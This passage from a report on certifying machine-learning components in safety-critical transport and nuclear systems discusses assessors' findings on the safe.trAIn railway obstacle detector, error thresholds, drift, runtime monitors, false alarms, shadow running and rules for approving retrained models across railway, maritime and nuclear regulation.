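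The project had not examined whether its software tools were fit for safety work. Many of them probably belong in T3, the strictest tool class in the railway software standard, because their errors can end up in the product and users can't fully check their output. For example, if a labelling tool shifted every outline by a few pixels, the same error would affect the training and test data, and the test scores would not reveal it.

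Röhrig also reports weaknesses in the detector as a whole. The project considered detection paths that work in different ways but did not fully implement them, and it was unclear whether combining the components improved performance. Early tests showed that the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. Röhrig and Walter (2025) state in a summary sheet for *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* that this rules out that use.

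A second assessor, TÜV NORD, reached similar conclusions. Its *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system did not achieve its required range of 600 m. With the braking figures used earlier for a train at 100 km/h, a train travelling at about 106 km/h could stop within 600 m, so a shorter range would mean a lower speed limit. TÜV NORD found the safety evidence less mature than for conventional software. It judged the method suitable in principle but found that it needed to be applied more thoroughly.

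In Siemens Mobility's milder account, Meller and colleagues report that the assessors found the approach plausible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. They describe the approach as a basis for future approvals, and had never intended to produce a complete safety case. Röhrig also considers the basic method promising. The project's way of building a safety case appears reasonable in all the reports, but only the assessors' reports show how far the detector was from approval.

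TÜV Rheinland was a funded partner in the project, so it was assessing a case built partly on its own advice. Its criticism suggests that this did not make it lenient, but a real approval would need a more independent assessor.

### A place for errors that nobody can fix

As a result of the assessment, the project added a "Section 2½" to the technical safety report that EN 50129 requires. Section 2 of that report normally shows that the system works correctly, and Section 3 covers what happens when something breaks. The new section covers uncertainties that fit neither. For example, when a network misses a crouching person, it isn't working correctly, but nothing has broken.

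This section focuses on dangerous errors that testers have found but developers could not remove. For example, if developers retrain a network with more images of crouching people, it may detect them but start to miss people partly hidden by a signal post. The developers may then have to leave a known error in place and argue that other parts of the system make it tolerable.

For the depot train, an entry in this section could give the conditions in which the network misses crouching people, how often it misses them, and which measure reduces the risk, such as a fence or a lower speed. An assessor can judge that entry much better than a general statement that neural networks are imperfect.

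The nearest nuclear counterpart is Argonne's mock application for a fault diagnosis tool. Sandia's questions about prior probabilities and thresholds resemble TÜV Rheinland's doubts about safe.trAIn, but Sandia could check much of the tool against known physics. Unlike TÜV Rheinland, however, Sandia had no required failure probability to judge against. For ships, a certificate under the MASS Code doesn't show how anyone assessed a learned component.

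### How a safety case can look better than it is

A component threshold may have little to do with the safety target. Suppose the person detector misses 0.6 per cent of people and the track detector wrongly places another 0.6 per cent beside the track. Each component has an error rate below 1 per cent, but together they fail for

1 − 0.994² = 0.012,

or about 1.2 per cent of people, which is above the target. In this example, the developer could divide the permitted 1 per cent between the components. It is much harder to calculate how many people the train would miss if 2 per cent of the labels were wrong. Zeller and Schnitzer therefore leave such thresholds to a team of railway, safety and AI experts. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds can create a "false sense of confidence". An assessor can at least check that the team set each threshold before it saw the results and recorded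 its reasons.

A high average score can also hide serious failures. Suppose the track detector scores 0.92 on 990 test images and zero on the other ten. Its mean score is 0.911, which would pass a threshold of 0.90. If those ten were the only images with snow on the rails, the detector would pass despite losing the track completely in every image with snow. Setting a separate requirement for each condition helps, but only for conditions the developer has listed.

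That list, like the list of 22 concerns, may be incomplete. The project compiled the concerns from research literature, and Zeller and Schnitzer recommend extending the list when new ones emerge in an application. Evidence for all 22 would show that the developer had dealt with the known concerns, but an unknown one could still cause an accident. The developer can also check the list against the topic lists in UL 4600, but this wouldn't prove it complete either.

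The assessor may also lack the knowledge to find these weaknesses. TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD observe that assessing machine learning involves less checking against fixed rules and more individual expert judgement. Zeller's keynote gives a good example of the judgement needed. The developers tested whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail", and found both. Someone with little experience of machine learning might have accepted this result. But the two concepts had identical scores, which Zeller took as a sign that the network was responding to something the images had in common, such as the setting, rather than to the vehicle or the person.

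Common criteria could make assessments depend less on who carries them out. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) has announced an audit catalogue that translates technical, legal and ethical requirements for AI into criteria an assessor can verify, but the announcement alone is not evidence of how well the catalogue works. In European rail, one poor judgement could also affect later assessments, because other assessment bodies generally have to accept it for equivalent conditions.

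### Conventional safety cases also depend on judgement

A developer could reply that this standard is unfair, because experts also decide which hazards to include for a conventional signalling system and how much testing is enough. Röhrig concedes that tests never cover every scenario in a complex system, with or without machine learning. Thomas and Conrad write that many arguments in a safety case for machine learning are not simply true or false, and recommend stating how uncertain each one is.

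The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject a learned component merely because its safety case contains expert judgement. It is a less persuasive reason to accept the same kind of case for both technologies, because assessing a neural network depends more on individual opinion. Conventional software can be assessed using readable code and approved combinations of techniques, whereas the assessor of a neural network has to rely more on tests and judge whether they were representative and their thresholds strict enough. If testing reveals a dangerous error in conventional software, the assessor can normally insist that the developer correct it, but for a neural network error described in Section 2½, the assessor has to decide whether the train may run with it.

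## Monitoring in service and approving changes

An approval covers one model in one set of conditions, but conditions keep changing. For example, the depot train's network might have learned to detect people from images in which nearly all track workers wear orange jackets. If the railway then switches to yellow ones, the tests behind the approval no longer match the conditions the network works in, even though the software is unchanged.

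CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use "data drift" for cases where the training data no longer represent what the system encounters in operation, and "model drift" for cases where the relationship the model learned no longer holds. In a steam generator, for example, deposits build up on the tubes over the years, so the same flows and temperatures can later correspond to a different water level. Because each reading still looks ordinary, a check for unusual readings might not detect the change.

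Moving a model to a new location can have the same effect as changing its environment. The regulators give the example of a plant that takes a camera system used to detect fires in an auxiliary building and reuses it in a room with safety equipment. The software is identical, but nobody has shown that it works in the new room.

The correct output for a given input can change too, although Zeller and Schnitzer ruled this out for safe.trAIn's detector. If a railway started installing new equipment between the rails, for example, the correct label for an object there would change from obstacle to harmless.

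### Falling performance is slow to show

Counting a detector's misses is a slow way to notice that it is failing, because trains meet so few dangerous obstacles. The 20 trains on the example line together meet ten a year. If the miss rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the fleet would miss one obstacle every two years on average, and would have a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing none in the first year. Nobody labels the images in ordinary operation, so a miss is discovered only if the train hits the obstacle or somebody else sees it.

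The operator therefore needs measurements that change sooner. It could put a dummy beside the depot exit and record the distance at which the network first detects it. If that distance fell from 150 to 120 m within a month, the camera might be dirty or misaligned. The operator could also track how often the network disagrees with a second detector.

Some changes are seasonal, so an operator who wants to compare this November's fog with last November's has to keep its logs for much longer than the MASS Code's 30-day minimum.

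### How a monitor recognises an unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor usually can't tell whether an answer is right, but it can measure how far an input lies from the training data. A common method uses the numbers that the network calculates internally on the way to its answer. A real network produces hundreds or thousands of these for each image, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose that across the training images the first number averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The monitor calculates

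distance = √[((x₁ − 4) / 1)² + ((x₂ − 10) / 2)²].

An image with the values 5 and 12 has a distance of 1.4, which is unremarkable. An image with the values 7 and 18 has a distance of 5. If the two values are independent and normally distributed, only 0.01 per cent of ordinary images have a distance above 4.3. An operator who accepts that rate of false alarms sets the threshold at 4.3, and the monitor then flags only the second image.

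Real images rarely follow such a neat distribution, so the developer has to set the threshold using recordings from service. A more basic weakness is that the network does not necessarily get unfamiliar images wrong. It might detect the person in the second image and miss someone in a yellow jacket in the first.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent sounds low. But a monitor that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, which gives

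86,400 × 0.0001 = 8.6 false alarms a day,

each perhaps an emergency stop. The trains on the example line run for 5,000 hours a year each, so the whole fleet would have 36,000 false alarms a year, compared with ten dangerous obstacles.

To cut false alarms to about one per train per month, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 4.3 to 5.3. The monitor would then accept the image with a distance of 5.

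The train could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only about once in three years of continuous running. However, low sun or a large puddle usually stays in view for more than a second. If half of all false alarms carried over into the next check, the train would still stop about four times a day. It may be better to slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists.

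The weekly number of alarms is also useful. One train on the example line makes about 346,000 checks a week, so the operator should expect about 35 false alarms. If that number doubles and stays there, something has probably changed in the camera or the surroundings, even if every alarm was harmless.

### Operators who stop checking

On the container ship, the monitor might alert the officer ashore rather than stop the ship. With 8.6 false alerts a day and one real problem a month, about one alert in 260 would be real, and most people would soon start dismissing the alerts.

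IMO wants designers to keep the number of alerts low, especially urgent ones, and to limit each situation to one alert where practicable. It also wants an alert when a critical system has left its operational design domain or is about to. These aims conflict to some extent, because a system that warns earlier usually gives more false warnings. The MASS Code adds that watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive, but does not explain how.

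An operator can at least measure how attentive its officers are. Airports do this with their screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags. A control centre could occasionally add a simulated boat to the officer's display, as long as the ship did not steer around it. If officers noticed 19 of 20 such boats in the first month and 13 of 20 a year later, the safety case would be relying on closer supervision than the officers were now providing.

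### Shadow running

If the depot train's developer retrains the network with images of yellow jackets, the new version can first run in shadow mode, processing the same images as the approved version without controlling the train. Zeller and Schnitzer propose shadow mode or test tracks for finding problems with operational data.

Six months of shadow running on the example line would produce 180 million checks. If the two versions disagreed in 1 of every 100,000 checks, people would have 1,800 cases to review, a manageable number. They would learn how often the new version raises false alarms, whether it is fast enough on the train's computer, and whether it detects people in yellow jackets whom the old version missed.

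They would learn much less about missed obstacles. The fleet meets only about five dangerous obstacles in six months, so it would take 30 years to collect the 299 encounters that could support a 1 per cent target. Comparing the versions also cannot reveal a person whom both miss, and they are likely to miss many of the same obstacles because they share most of their training data.

Shadow running is less informative for a system that chooses manoeuvres. If the container ship's approved program turns to starboard when the new one would have held its course, the other vessel responds to the turn, and the effect of holding course can be studied only in a simulator. The network that estimates water level is much easier to check because the ordinary gauges provide a comparison every second. However, six months of steady operation would include few emergencies, if any.

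### Retraining on a railway

If the new version does well, the operator will want to put it in control. Only the file of weights has changed, not the program that runs the network.

The maintenance rules in CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023) apply to every change. Before starting work, the supplier decides whether the change is major or minor and records the reasons. From SIL 1 upwards, the assessor evaluates that decision. The supplier then carries out an impact analysis to determine which verification, validation and assessment it has to repeat. The change must be authorised before the supplier implements it, and the work returns to an earlier phase of the lifecycle and continues through all the later phases again.

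An impact analysis can save a lot of retesting when conventional software changes. If a programmer reduces the overspeed margin from 5 to 4 km/h, the analysis may show that the doors don't need retesting. Retraining a neural network, however, can change its output for any image, so the analysis can rule out effects on the surrounding software but not on any part of the network's own task.

Suppose testers run both versions on the same 1,000 staged obstacles. The old version misses ten and the new one misses eight. If the old version detected six of those eight, retraining has introduced six new failures, even though total misses fell. Testers who repeated only the yellow-jacket tests might not have found any of these new failures.

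CENELEC applies the same maintenance rules even if a supplier treats the weights as "application data", the standard's term for settings such as the layout of a particular station. It also requires the impact analysis to consider the combined effect of several changes, which may call for a complete retest. Repeated retraining could eventually count as a significant change under European law and require a full new risk assessment.

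The supplier must be able to return to the previous release, but doing so may not be safe here because that release is poor at recognising yellow jackets. While the supplier investigates and corrects a reported problem, it must take measures in proportion to the risk, and the simplest might be to have staff wear orange jackets again.

### Retraining on a ship

Whether a ship needs another survey after a neural network's weights change may depend on how the flag administration interprets the MASS Code. In paragraph 5.2.2.4, IMO calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates that could affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. The submitter could argue that no survey is necessary because new weights are unlikely to crash the program or let an intruder in. The administration could reply that a network is not stable if it gives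 different answers from before.

The submitter has to re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change. Paragraph 6.4.2 requires the submitter to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment only if the change alters that concept. If the network still does the same job in the same waters, the concept may not change, and paragraph 6.4.2 would then not require a new assessment.

The Code's table of approval documents has a similar gap. When the approved concept or its assumptions change in service, the table calls for updates to the risk assessment and several other documents, but not for a new test plan or test report. Other provisions require testing throughout the software's life. Surveyors also test functions and inspect operating records at the annual survey where appropriate, but the ship could have sailed with the new weights for months by then.

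An administration can close these gaps at the first approval, because the Code allows it to impose conditions for maintaining the agreed level of safety. One condition could be that new weights always count as a major modification and must pass the full set of model tests.

### Retraining in a nuclear plant

In the United States, 10 CFR 50.59 governs which changes a nuclear plant may make without prior approval from the NRC. The plant needs a licence amendment if, among other things, the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. It also needs one if the change could create a new type of accident. Retraining a network that only displays the water level would probably stay within these limits, provided operators don't depend on it in an accident. Retraining one that moves the water valve is a harder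 case, because poor control of the valve can trip the reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. This would help with a pump whose failure rate is well known. For the valve network, the operator would need a failure probability before and after retraining, but in 2024 the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts wrote that no method existed to calculate one.

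The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also proposes to let operators change their methods of analysis more freely if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking models and quantifying uncertainty. The proposal could make it easier to use learned models in safety calculations, but is not aimed at software that operates a valve.

In Britain, nuclear site licences require operators to classify modifications by their safety significance, and ONR can require operators to get its agreement before making the more serious ones.

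### Can an authority approve a change plan in advance?

Because all this takes time, a developer might prefer to have a plan approved once and then update the model within its limits. The plan could fix the network's structure, the kinds of images the developer may add, the tests and the pass marks. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. But the Act's high-risk duties do not directly bind makers of trains and marine equipment, so this provision is of little use to them.

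None of the three sectors clearly offers a way to approve planned changes in advance. On a railway, the supplier can write its maintenance procedures in advance, but every change still needs its own analysis and authorisation. A flag administration could perhaps accept a change plan as one of its conditions. The American nuclear rule comes closest, since a plant may make any change that stays within the rule's limits, but an operator would struggle to show that a retrained network stays within them. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC mention a "pre-determined change control and notification process", but in a passage on systems whose failure has little or no direct effect on safety.

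A plan with a fixed set of tests would also become less reliable over time. If the developer tries every new version on the same 299 encounters and keeps the versions that pass, the network gradually becomes fitted to those encounters. The plan would have to require new encounters for each version, and staging them is expensive.

Automation can reduce some of the other work. The safe.trAIn project set up a development process that produces part of the safety evidence automatically. Zeller and Schnitzer note that experts still have to judge some of the results, and their process includes an independent assessment before the train enters operation.

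### Why networks don't keep learning in service

Continual learning would make these problems far worse. If a network adjusted its weights once a minute, a train running all day would use 1,440 versions of it, and each train in a fleet of 20 would soon have a different network. CENELEC does not explicitly ban this, but it requires that each change be authorised in advance and that the supplier be able to reproduce each release, neither of which is practical at that pace. Test results would also go out of date almost immediately, a problem that CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise about systems that adapt to new data.

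The network would also have no reliable source of correct answers. Nobody labels the images in service, so it might have to learn from its own output. If it misclassified yellow jackets as trackside signs, each new jacket could reinforce the error. A fleet can still benefit from experience if the trains collect images, people label them and the developer uses them to train the next frozen model.

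### Accidents and breakdowns

Two accidents on driverless metros had conventional causes. In June 2019, a train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. Investigators found that a broken wire had kept the signal to change direction from reaching the motors. In May 2021, an empty train driven manually by a member of staff collided with a driverless passenger train in Kuala Lumpur, injuring more than 200 people. The official inquiry blamed human error.

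In June 2021, the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a research vessel that used machine learning to recognise objects in camera images, turned back from its first attempt to cross the Atlantic because of a mechanical fault.

None of these failures was in a learned component, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often such components fail, but they are still relevant to the design of systems that contain them. In Yokohama, checking that the train was moving the right way would have been more useful than checking that the computer had sent the right command. The Kuala Lumpur collision shows that manual driving, a common fallback for driverless trains, also has risks.

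If a learned component contributes to an accident, the ship's log may not be enough to explain it, because IMO does not explicitly require the log to include camera images or model versions. The flag administration would have to ask for these before the ship sails.
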